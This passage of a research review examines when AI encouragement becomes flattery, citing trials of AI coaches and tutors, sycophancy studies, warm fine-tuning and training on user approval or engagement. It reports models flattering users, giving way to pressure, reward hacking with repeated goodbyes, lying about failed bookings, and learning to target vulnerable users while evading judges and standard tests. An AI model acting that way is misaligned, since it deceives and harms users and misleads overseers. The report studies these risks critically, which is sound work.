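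The coach had a much clearer effect on how much people used the app. People who had it spent 5.6 times as long in the app, and the extra time was spread over every screen, not only the chat. A company that compared the two versions by minutes of use would have judged the coach a great success. Yet both groups mostly said that the weekly plan, the flower and the notifications had kept them on track.

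Beebo may also have been too gentle. One participant complained that it "was talking me out of doing the work" by offering to make plans easier, and another that it never pushed for more. Others, including people with injuries, liked its gentleness. Jörke and colleagues think the change in mindset could lead to more activity later, as some theories of behaviour change predict. That is plausible, but four weeks was too short to test it. Someone who comes to believe that their current activity level is good for them could also feel less need to increase it.

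### Motivation in education, and after the AI is gone

Studies in education report larger effects than the walking trials, but they mostly measure something other than behavior. *Advancing Educational Outcomes with Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, McKaller and colleagues, 2025), an abstract from the University of Alabama group that did the analysis of 71 studies, reports an average effect on motivation of 0.74 across 73 studies and 8,342 people. The figure is Hedges' *g*, which is *d* corrected for small samples. It isn't comparable with the effect on steps in the Fitbit trial, which was about a seventh as large, because the education studies averaged only about 114 people each and a student's motivation score can rise without the student doing any more work.

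The group's educational psychologist also warns in Stuff that there are few long-term studies, so the benefits may fade as the novelty wears off. College students seemed to gain more than younger learners. There is also evidence that general-purpose assistants do not reliably increase students' interest in the material, while tools made for learning are better at supporting persistence.

Other reviews give similar averages. *Are We Overestimating the Power of Generative AI?* covers 56 studies with 5,215 people and finds an overall effect on learning of 0.69, with moderate effects on motivation and engagement. *Motivated by Machines?* covers 24 studies of people learning English, with 7,075 participants, and finds an effect on motivation of 0.61. The gains were strongest for learners' confidence, their picture of themselves as future English speakers, and their experience of learning. The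 effect was not statistically significant for intrinsic motivation, the interest in the work itself that would be most likely to keep someone going once the tool is gone.

Trials that later remove the AI have mostly found harm or very small gains. The fractions experiments by Liu and colleagues were part of a series with 1,222 participants that also covered reading comprehension. Across the series, people who had used an AI assistant did worse and were more likely to give up once it was gone. The researchers suggest that using the assistant led people to expect immediate answers and deprived them of the experience of working through difficulty.

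But that assistant helped with the task and was not meant to encourage anyone. A better test of encouragement would give one group an AI that only encourages them, give another group no AI, and then measure how long both groups keep trying alone. None of the studies in this section did that.

### Goals at work and in private life

Trials of AI coaching come closer to testing encouragement, because the coach usually can't do the work for the person. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) asked 517 employed adults in Britain and the United States to set three career goals for the coming month. Some talked for about 22 minutes with "Leon", an AI coach running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Others answered written questions on the same topics for at least 20 minutes, and the rest only typed in their goals.

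Two weeks later, the researchers asked people how much progress they had made, on a scale from 1 to 7. The 323 people in the analysis gave these averages:

- 3.45 after the AI coach
- 3.34 after the written questions
- 3.02 with no support

The coach did better than no support (*d* = 0.33). It did only slightly better than the questionnaire (*d* = 0.08), and that difference could easily have been chance. Yet straight after the session, people were much more satisfied with the coach than with the questionnaire (*d* = 0.52). The exercise studies also found a large difference in liking but a small one in progress.

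The coach did make people feel more accountable, meaning that they expected to answer for what they did next. It beat the questionnaire by 0.43 on that measure. People who felt more accountable also reported more progress, and Schimpf and colleagues conclude that this is the coach's main advantage over writing alone. But the researchers randomly assigned the coach, not the feeling of accountability, so the link may exist because more conscientious people both feel more accountable and get more done. Feeling accountable to an app might also lead people to overstate their progress when they report it to the same app.

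*Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 543 people. Guidance and feedback from a chatbot helped people set better goals and make more workable plans, but did not increase their commitment or their intention to act.

Having the AI write the goals seems to be even worse. In *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026), 470 people reflected on their past year. Half then wrote three goals for themselves, while a language model used the others' reflections to write three goals for each of them. The model's goals were far better by the usual criteria of being specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and tied to a date (*d* = 2.26). But people felt that the model's goals were less their own (*d* = 1.38) and were less committed to them (*d* = 1.19). After two weeks, 73% of those who had written their own goals had acted on at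 least two of them, compared with 47% of those who got the model's.

That gap of 26 percentage points is among the largest differences in behaviour in these trials, and it counts against the AI. Ownership fell most among people with little confidence in their abilities, who may be the most likely to ask for help. The two coaching results are compatible because Leon asked questions and worked out the goals with the person. This suggests that an assistant should ask the runner what she wants from the season before it proposes a plan, and let her write the goal in her own words, even if they are vague.

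Neither trial shows whether people reached their goals. Schimpf and colleagues checked on month-long goals after two weeks, and Chi and colleagues recorded whether people had acted on a goal at all.

### Does it matter that the words come from an AI?

Morris and Maes's coding trial, described earlier, found that people worked longer after identical feedback if they believed it came from a human. Hofer and colleagues asked nine interviewees to rank ten messages from the walking study, then rank them again after learning how the system had produced each one. Messages from the plain language model fell by an average of 0.6 places, and ready-made messages chosen by the bandit rose by the same amount. One participant trusted a "learning system" more than "just normal AI". The language model's messages still ranked well ahead.

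Nine people are too few to settle the question, and they judged messages they had already received. Earlier research is also mixed. Hofer and colleagues cite one study in which people rated the same advice as less reliable and less empathetic when it was labeled as AI, and another on exercise messages that found otherwise.

An AI label can also make people more candid. Some of the nine told the walking app about anxiety, overwork or bereavement because no person would read it and judge them, and one didn't want to burden friends. This supports the idea that people may find it easier to admit a missed week to a machine. The accountability that people felt towards Leon also complicates Arnett's argument that approval from an AI means little because the AI gives up nothing to offer it. People may feel that they ought to report back just because they expect a check-in, at least for two weeks,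 without needing to win a coach's respect.

### What personalisation adds

The Fitbit trial offers the best evidence on personalisation, because three of its groups got one message a day from the same library. Random messages did little better than no messages. The difference in the second month was 63 steps a day, which could have been chance. Matching messages to people's answers in the opening survey did no better than choosing at random. Lee and colleagues suggest that what holds people back changes from day to day, so a survey soon goes out of date. Only the bandit algorithm, which kept learning from people's steps, clearly beat random selection, and only in the first month.

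Even that result may have little to do with tailoring messages to individuals. Compared with random selection, the bandit sent 10% more messages about people's ability to be active and 7% more evening messages. If those messages work better for nearly everyone, sending more of them to all users could produce much of the same gain without personalisation. To test this, researchers would need another group that got whichever messages work best on average, which neither the Fitbit trial nor the trial with diabetes patients had.

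The evidence that people like personal wording is stronger than the evidence that it changes what they do. Song and colleagues measured ratings and motivation but not steps. Bloom measured steps, but its coach changed the planning, notifications and conversation together, and the trial was too small to detect a modest effect. The career trial made a cleaner comparison between a conversation that adapted to each person and a fixed set of questions. Both got people to think about what they wanted, and most of the gain in progress came with the fixed questions.

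## When does encouragement become flattery, and what does flattery do?

In the trials of AI coaching and messaging, people often liked personal encouragement more than they acted on it. People also like flattery, so a user's approval of a reply can't show whether it was encouragement or flattery.

Encouragement becomes flattery when an assistant, to please the user, changes what it states or implies about whether the work is good, the plan is sound or the user is in the right. Encouragement supports the person's effort while keeping to the judgment that the evidence supports. One test is whether the assistant would have reached the same judgment if the user had hoped for the opposite one.

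A user can test for flattery by pasting the same work into two new chats, once as their own and once as a stranger's work that they have doubts about. Replies vary by chance, so the test takes a few attempts, but praise that keeps disappearing in the second chat probably had little to do with the work. Researchers use a similar method, keeping the task fixed and varying the user's stated opinion. A verdict that stays the same can still be wrong without being flattery.

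Tone doesn't determine whether a reply is flattery. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes a bad poem. A considerate reply can acknowledge why the user likes it and still point out its flaws, while a curt "I like the poem" can be flattery.

### A weak business plan, answered twice

Suppose a man plans to leave his job and spend his $20,000 savings on a coffee van. He needs to sell 150 cups a day to break even and expects to sell 200. His only evidence is from one weekday, when he counted 60 cups sold at a rival van on the same street. He asks an assistant for its opinion and adds that he has dreamed of this for years.

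A flattering assistant calls the plan bold and well researched, praises the target of 200 cups, and assures him that people who follow their dreams rarely regret it.

In an encouraging answer, the assistant tells him that the plan would probably lose money as it stands, because he counted less than half the customers he needs. It adds that counting a rival's customers was a good idea, and suggests that he keep his job, rent a van for two Saturdays and see how many cups he sells.

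Both answers are friendly and contain praise. But the second praises something he did well, and its figures would be the same if he had asked the assistant to talk him out of the plan. An answer that only called the plan hopeless wouldn't flatter him, but it wouldn't help him do anything.

Real flattery can be less subtle. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, describes a case from the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. A Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had called a plan to sell excrement on a stick "genius" and recommended investing $30,000 in it.

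Flattery can also work by omission. For *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a study of how people judge sycophantic AI in everyday tasks, researchers wrote instructions for assistants that flatter to different degrees. The strongest version requires the assistant to agree with the user and never contradict them. A milder version requires a warm, confident tone, few expressions of doubt and no direct criticism. An assistant following the milder version might never call a bad plan good, but it could discuss the appeal of a coffee van without mentioning the 60 cups, and the man might still resign.

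### What agreement does to people in a quarrel

Some of the best evidence on the effects of flattery comes from experiments about personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 language models with people and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often on average. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. These tests took place in 2025, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

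The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour.

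| Experiment | People | Belief that one was right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | 804 | 62% higher with flattery | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, stated source varied | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In the live chats, the differences were about one point on the seven-point scale for being right and half a point for willingness to repair. In letters to the other person, half of the participants who had received flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had not. This may be partly because the flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

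These figures probably overstate what flattery does compared with a balanced answer. In the live chats, according to a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other was told to treat them as the opposite. The experiments had no neutral chatbot, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. So some of the gap may come from the second chatbot's condemnation. Nobody had judged who was at fault in the real conflicts, and some participants must have been right, though a chatbot that takes every user's side can't help them find out whether they were.

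### Why people go back to the flatterer

Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the first experiment and the live chats, they also reported 6% to 9% more trust in the model and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions.

People usually stop going to advisers who serve them badly, but participants preferred the flattering chatbot even though it served them badly. The harm is hard for users to notice, since someone a chatbot talks out of apologising may never learn how the apology would have gone. Participants called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one, and in the second experiment flattery had more effect on people who thought its source was objective.

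A company that compared the two chatbots by ratings or return visits would therefore choose the one that left people more certain and less willing to reconcile. Training a model on users' approval also pushes it toward agreeing with them. But the experiments measured what people intended to do after one conversation, and some might tire of constant agreement.

Some evidence suggests that too much flattery puts people off. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people judged replies to personal and work conflicts at five levels, from critical to extremely flattering. Moderate validation raised their trust in the AI and their view of its competence, but excessive validation lowered both because the AI seemed biased and too eager to please. Companies competing for users may therefore avoid the most extreme flattery. But the flattering chatbot in the live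 chats took users' side about as often as leading commercial models did, and people trusted it more, so flattery seems able to do plenty of harm before it puts people off.

### Does training a model to be warm make it less accurate?

Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone made no significant difference to people's judgments when the model's verdict stayed the same. But training a model to sound warm may change its verdicts.

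For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer without changing their content. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations, then compared each with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

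The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" in a question about the capital of France. The Oxford Internet Institute's 2026 summary of the work gives the example of coughing to prevent a heart attack. Most models reply that this is a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

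The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model, so a developer running only those tests could miss the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. Those models stayed about as accurate as before or improved, which suggests that the warmth, not the extra training, reduced accuracy. Asking for warmth through a system prompt had weaker and less consistent effects.

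Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this. They trained three models on nearly 16,000 conversations from the same source and included a version with the original replies, which had not been made warmer. That version also became less reliable. On a test of common falsehoods, it did no better than the warm version in any of the three models. They attribute the decline to the mismatch between long, rambling chats and short factual questions.

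The two control groups gave conflicting results, perhaps because the teams used different models and amounts of data, or because a concise style improves accuracy by itself. But another experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that warmth does some harm. They made two versions of a training set that was closer to the test questions. One was warm throughout, and the other matched the tone to the task, with direct answers for mathematics, firm ones for false claims and warm ones for emotional support.

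One of their tests measured honesty by checking whether a model under pressure contradicts what it states elsewhere. Constant warmth lowered the honesty scores of all three models, from 50% to 27% in the worst case. The models with matched tones always scored higher than the constantly warm ones, though two still scored lower than they had at the start. So a developer can probably make an assistant warm with grieving people without making it vague about medicine, but a general instruction to be warmer is a risky way to do it.

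### Tutors that give way

A student often can't tell whether a tutor's answer is right, which makes flattery especially risky in teaching. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, argue that learning requires a tutor to point out misconceptions and help the student correct them, which they call "corrective friction". They built a benchmark, EduFrameTrap, to test whether AI tutors keep correcting students who push for agreement.

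It contains 360 misconceptions from six subjects, including physics, economics and computer science. In each short dialogue, the student states the misconception, the tutor replies, the student applies pressure, and the tutor replies again. Only the last reply counts. The student might bring in an advanced idea that doesn't apply (such as relativity in a beginner's question about motion), claim that their notes support them, or beg the tutor not to say they're wrong.

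The two models tested, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each gave way in about 14% of dialogues, but to different kinds of pressure:

| Pressure from the student | GPT-5.2 gave way | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way |
|---|---|---|
| An advanced idea that doesn't apply | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| An appeal to notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| A plea for reassurance | 18.1% | 8.9% |

The true rates may be higher. The same two models also served as judges, and GPT-5.2 marked none of its own replies as sycophantic. Kasneci and Kasneci settled the 530 cases where the judges disagreed and found sycophancy in 520 of them. They also checked 98 replies that both judges passed and found ten of them sycophantic. If that rate held for all the replies that both judges passed, the overall rate of sycophancy would be more than a fifth, although 98 is a small sample.

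Many of these cases were hard to judge because a tutor that politely gives in can look like it is teaching well. It reassures the student, concedes part of the point and never quite returns to the error. The benchmark also used misconceptions written by an AI and involved no real students, so it can't show how often giving in leaves a student with a lasting false belief.

### How often it happens in personal guidance

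The figures above come from tests that researchers designed to bring out flattery. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) offers some of the best data on ordinary use. The company randomly sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader checked whether Claude stood by its views when challenged, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly.

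Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships produced the most sycophantic conversations, roughly a third of the total, because people ask about them far more often. For example, Claude would agree that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or help someone read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

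Pressure mattered here, as it did with the tutors. The rate was 18% when people pushed back and 9% when they didn't. People pushed back most often about relationships, in 21% of conversations.

The 9% can't be compared directly with the 51% that Cheng and colleagues found, because those researchers chose posts by people who were in the wrong, while many people who ask Claude for advice have done nothing wrong. Anthropic also set the definition and used its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to grade the responses. The rate for spirituality is especially hard to interpret, since there may be no agreed answer for Claude to maintain.

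Anthropic used the patterns it found to write practice conversations for training newer models. It then gave those models the first part of real conversations in which earlier versions had flattered the user. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved on other topics too. The company can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training, because many other things changed between the models.

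### When agreement feeds a delusion

Many people who get bad advice about a quarrel have friends who will disagree with it. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, consider people who may have nobody to do that and who already hold a troubling belief. *Folie à deux* is the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. The feedback loop they propose works like this:

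1. The user voices a suspicion, for example that colleagues left them out of lunch on purpose.
2. The chatbot, which training has made agreeable, treats the suspicion as reasonable.
3. The user takes the reply as confirmation from a well-informed outsider and becomes more certain.
4. The user's next message puts the suspicion more strongly. Because the chatbot bases each reply on the whole conversation, its replies become more suspicious as well.

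The user may also grow attached to the chatbot and talk less to people who would question the belief.

The user's confidence could build up quickly. Suppose the user thinks there is a 20% chance that the colleagues meant it, and believes the chatbot is twice as likely to agree if they did. One agreement raises the user's estimate to 33%, and three raise it to 67% if the user counts each as new evidence. But if the chatbot would have agreed either way, its agreement is not evidence. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a formal model in which sycophancy can lead even a perfectly rational user into such a spiral.

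Dohnány and colleagues tested the loop in 300 simulated conversations about the missed lunch. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played users with different levels of paranoia, and another played chatbots whose manner ranged from inquisitive to paranoid. A more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid reply from the other. The effect was somewhat stronger from user to chatbot (regression coefficient 0.45) than from chatbot to user (0.37). But no human took part, and the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, so the simulation shows that the loop can occur in text but doesn't establish that it affects people.

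Evidence from real users is more troubling but harder to interpret. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots in the logs it studied attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages, for example by describing an idea as worth billions. The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spirals by early 2026. Two of the psychiatrists who worked on the feedback-loop paper report similar cases among their own patients. Because these are all people for whom things went wrong, their chats can't show how often agreement leads to delusion, or whether they would have become ill anyway.

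*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that nobody knows what most of these people were suffering from, and that *folie à deux* is a poor description because a chatbot can't be psychotic. Dohnány and colleagues use the term as an analogy and don't claim that chatbots have beliefs. They expect the risk to be greatest for people with psychosis, who tend to form firm beliefs on little evidence, and for isolated or socially anxious people. They call much of their account speculative and don't know how common the loop is.

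The difference between encouragement and flattery is especially important for these users. An assistant can take someone's fear seriously and help them decide whom to talk to without agreeing that their colleagues are plotting.

### Do some people need warmth before they can hear criticism?

A defender of gentler assistants might reply that correct feedback is useless if the person stops listening. Kasneci and Kasneci accept that blunt correction can make some learners give up, and that feedback sometimes makes performance worse. They count a warm or cautious reply as sycophantic only if it endorses or seriously obscures an error under pressure. *Why AI Tutors Need Corrective Courage* (2026), a summary from their university, TUM in Munich, advises tutors to protect "the learner's confidence without protecting the misconception".

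Isley and colleagues tested how people react to more considerate criticism. They took replies to Reddit posters who were in the wrong, and had language models rewrite the replies to acknowledge the poster's point of view while still saying the poster was wrong. In an experiment with 200 people, the rewriting raised quality ratings of human replies by 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, but raised those of AI replies, which were probably gentler to begin with, by only 0.13. Participants also thought the poster would be more likely to listen to the considerate version. The overall pattern held even among participants who thought the poster was in the wrong.

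That supports the case for tact, but the participants judged criticism of someone else. The first experiment by Cheng and colleagues came closer to testing criticism of oneself, because people imagined being the person at fault. A warm, human-like style did not significantly change their willingness to repair the conflict. Neither study followed people who had received real criticism to see whether they acted on it.

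Tact also makes flattery harder to measure. Isley and colleagues found that the considerate rewrites scored higher on common tests of "social sycophancy", which check for traits such as validation and positivity, even though the verdict almost never changed. Training an assistant to do well on such tests could make it colder without making it more honest.

Isley and colleagues found that asking a model to be more considerate can make it more deferential, and the warm models in the work by Ibrahim and colleagues did worst with sad users, who may be most in need of kindness. Having the model reach its own judgment first and then express it considerately worked better. For the man with the coffee van, the assistant would compare the 60 cups with the 150 before considering how to break the news.

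## What does a model learn when it is rewarded for approval or return visits?

Whether an assistant tends to give the man with the coffee van an honest answer or a flattering one depends largely on what its training rewards. A developer can reward the quality of an answer, the user's approval of it, or some sign that the user will stay longer or come back, and each of these teaches the model something different.

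### When flattery starts to win

Suppose the reward signal combines two scores from 0 to 1. Quality measures whether an answer is accurate and useful, and approval measures how much the user likes it. If *w* is the weight on approval, then:

reward = (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval

Suppose the honest answer about the coffee van scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while the flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.95. If approval has weight *w* and quality has weight 1 − *w*, the honest answer's reward is 0.9 − 0.4*w* and the flattering answer's is 0.4 + 0.55*w*. The two are equal when *w* is about 0.53. With the same scores, the honest answer gets the higher reward at a weight of 0.50 (0.700 to 0.675), and the flattering one does at 0.55 (0.703 to 0.680).

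The flattering answer wins at a lower weight when the flattery is harder to spot. If it merely leaves out the 60 cups, a grader might give it 0.7 for quality, and it would then win at any weight above about 0.31.

Training gradually changes how likely the model is to give each answer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised form of reinforcement learning in which training multiplies the chance of each answer by *e*^(*β* × reward) and then rescales the chances to add up to 1, where *β* is how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose the model flattered the man 20% of the time before training. With *w* at 0.6, weak training (*β* = 10) raises that to 33%, and strong training (*β* = 50) raises it to 89%. With *w* at 0.5, the same strong training cuts it to 7%. In this example, the weight on approval determines whether flattery becomes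 more or less common, and stronger training makes the change larger.

Shapira and colleagues proved that optimizing a model slightly for a reward increases its agreement with a user's false belief if the reward is higher, on average, for agreeing than for correcting. They then checked how often publicly available reward models, the programs that score answers during training, favor agreement in this way. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

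So training on people's preferences taught the right lesson more often than not, at least for questions of fact. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias towards agreement is stronger when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because that person may hold the misconception themselves. They didn't test this, but if they're right, that is a reason to trust users' ratings less than independent raters'.

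OpenAI has trained ChatGPT partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Meta has published a more detailed test of the same idea, in which Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained the company's chatbot to earn "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. They trained one model to predict which replies would get a heart, and used its predictions as a reward alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. Then they compared three versions of the chatbot on real users, with at least a million prompts each:

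| Weight on hearts (helpfulness 0.7, safety 0.3) | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Only about one message in a thousand initially got a heart, so the 28% rise added fewer than three hearts per 10,000 messages. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role play, relationship support and casual chat.

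The extra goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the developer intended. People often give a heart to a friendly closing message, so the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who hadn't finished. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. A company trying to prolong chats would want fewer goodbyes and more questions, so rewarding approval and rewarding product engagement can change a model's behavior in opposite ways.

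### How an average can hide a small group

Suppose 1,000 people each use an assistant for 20 minutes a day. After an update, 20 of them start using it for 30 minutes and the rest carry on as before. Average use rises by 1%, to 20.2 minutes, which is the same rise as if everyone had used it for an extra 12 seconds. An extra 12 seconds each would be trivial, but the 20 people who now use it for an extra 10 minutes might be sleeping less or seeing less of their friends.

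The problem is worse in practice because some people already use the assistant much more than others. If 2% of people use it ten times as much as everyone else, an increase of only about 6% in their use raises the average by 1%. A company can find such a group by looking at how use is spread across people.

Rewards have the same weakness. If flattering 2% of users raises their approval by 0.45 and changes nothing for anyone else, average approval rises by only 0.009. A person reading a chart might ignore that increase, but training can still teach the model to flatter those users, because doing so doesn't lower anyone else's approval.

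### The vulnerable 2%

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave the first demonstration that training on user feedback can single out such a group. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training, and put it through a loop:

1. The model talks to simulated users, played by another language model.
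2. The simulated users rate the conversations, and the researchers turn the best and worst ratings into thumbs up and thumbs down.
3. Training updates the model on those ratings.
4. The updated model has new conversations, and the loop repeats until approval stops rising.

They ran it in four settings, with 128,000 different opening situations in all. At first, every simulated user gave feedback that the model could exploit:

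| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Feels tempted by something harmful, such as drug use | Encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| Booking help | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Claim that the booking worked, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on an action | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Play down the risks, so that more users went ahead |
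| Political questions | Reveals an opinion in the question | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Because it is unrealistic that everyone in a therapy-like conversation would reward bad advice, the researchers reran that setting with only 2% of users vulnerable. These users had backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or relied heavily on the chatbot, and they approved when it encouraged them. The other users approved of sound advice.

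The model learned to tell the two groups apart. It encouraged harmful behaviour in the vulnerable users and gave everyone else appropriate answers. When the researchers gave it two descriptions that differed only in the user's character, it treated the users differently. The word "gullible" wasn't necessary, since other clues had the same effect.

Anyone testing the finished model would probably have missed this. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change even when the model had learned only from vulnerable users. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, its scores were the same as before training.

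The researchers then tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, the model behaved almost as harmfully in therapy conversations as it had without them, although it did better on the standard tests. A developer relying on those tests would have believed the problem was shrinking.

The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried several versions, including one with written principles and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. The judge often reduced the harm, but no version worked reliably. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of their trips, which is harder to notice.

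In the therapy and political settings, the judge caught most of the harmful replies, but the borderline ones it let through were enough to train the model to give more harmful replies. In the other two settings, the judge often missed the manipulation. Reading the model's reasoning would not have solved either problem, because when the researchers had the model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user.

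All the users were simulated, and the researchers instructed some of them to reward harmful replies. They acknowledge that the feedback in the smoking example was unrealistic. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour, but all the models, including the judge, are far weaker than current ones. The experiments show that training can teach a model to exploit users who reward harmful answers if it can recognise them, but they can't show how many real users would reward such answers.

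### What later work has found

Ratings from real users suggest that the basic problem also occurs outside simulations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that conversations in which Claude risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions received a larger share of thumbs up than conversations in general.

The pattern changed when there were signs that the distortion had happened. People still gave above-average ratings when they had adopted a false belief, but well below-average ones when the assistant had distorted their values or actions. Perhaps someone who regrets sending a message knows that the advice was bad, while someone with a new false belief has no reason to complain. If so, training on ratings would correct some kinds of harm and reinforce others.

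A newer experiment gives reason to doubt that a model would single out vulnerable users at all. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of such users from none to half, then tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. In half of the posts, the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

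The original model told 34% of the people in the wrong that they were not at fault. That share barely changed after training without validation-seekers, but it rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10 points of validation-seekers among the training users. The model also told more of the people in the right that they were not at fault, so it had become more lenient with both groups rather than worse at telling them apart.

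Asking the model to say directly if the poster was in the wrong barely helped. The share of wrongdoers it excused still rose by 11 percentage points, compared with 13 without the request. Common tests of sycophancy and empathy again did not detect the change.

The results seem to differ from those of the earlier experiments because the models had different information about users. Williams and colleagues gave their model clues about who was vulnerable, while Zhang and colleagues hid what each user wanted. When Zhang and colleagues included that information in training, their model did target people, excusing nearly everyone who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and becoming stricter with the others. Memory features are therefore a possible concern, because they give a model more information about each user. Users who have never mentioned wanting reassurance are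 also at risk, since a model that can't tell users apart may flatter them all.

Both experiments relied on simulated users, who may behave differently from people. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared simulated users with human ones. In the human conversations, sycophancy from either the user or the model predicted more sycophancy from the other. With simulated users, a more sycophantic message from the user was followed by a less sycophantic reply. Simulations may therefore miss how flattery builds up over a long conversation.

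### How Chai trained chatbots on engagement

Chai Research, which runs an app with companion chatbots, had already used real people's behaviour to make its chatbots more engaging. Its researchers argue in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) that a chatbot made for casual conversation should be judged by how entertaining it is, and that people show this by staying and coming back.

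The researchers started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on novels because fine-tuning on ordinary dialogue had made its replies dull. They then used 50 million partial conversations from the app, with records of what users did after each reply, to train a small reward model. It predicted whether a user would keep talking and whether they would press the button for a different reply. In the live app, GPT-J wrote four possible replies to each message, and the app showed the user the one that the reward model scored highest.

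This method, called best-of-*N* selection, shifts the product towards replies that the reward model scores highly, without changing the chatbot's weights. The shift grows with the number of replies to choose from. Going from four to sixteen made conversations about 14% longer, but it also cost more to run. Adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%.

To measure retention, the researchers gave different groups of new users different reward models and followed them for 30 days. These are the changes compared with having no reward model:

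| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30.3% gain would bring that to about 13%. Choosing among four replies with a small model still had a large effect, and it grew over the month.

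Avoiding replies that users wanted to replace doubled the gain in retention but hardly lengthened conversations. This suggests that people returned partly because the replies were better, not only because the conversations were harder to leave. But "better" means that users didn't reject the reply. The trial didn't measure whether anyone was happier, lonelier or more dependent.

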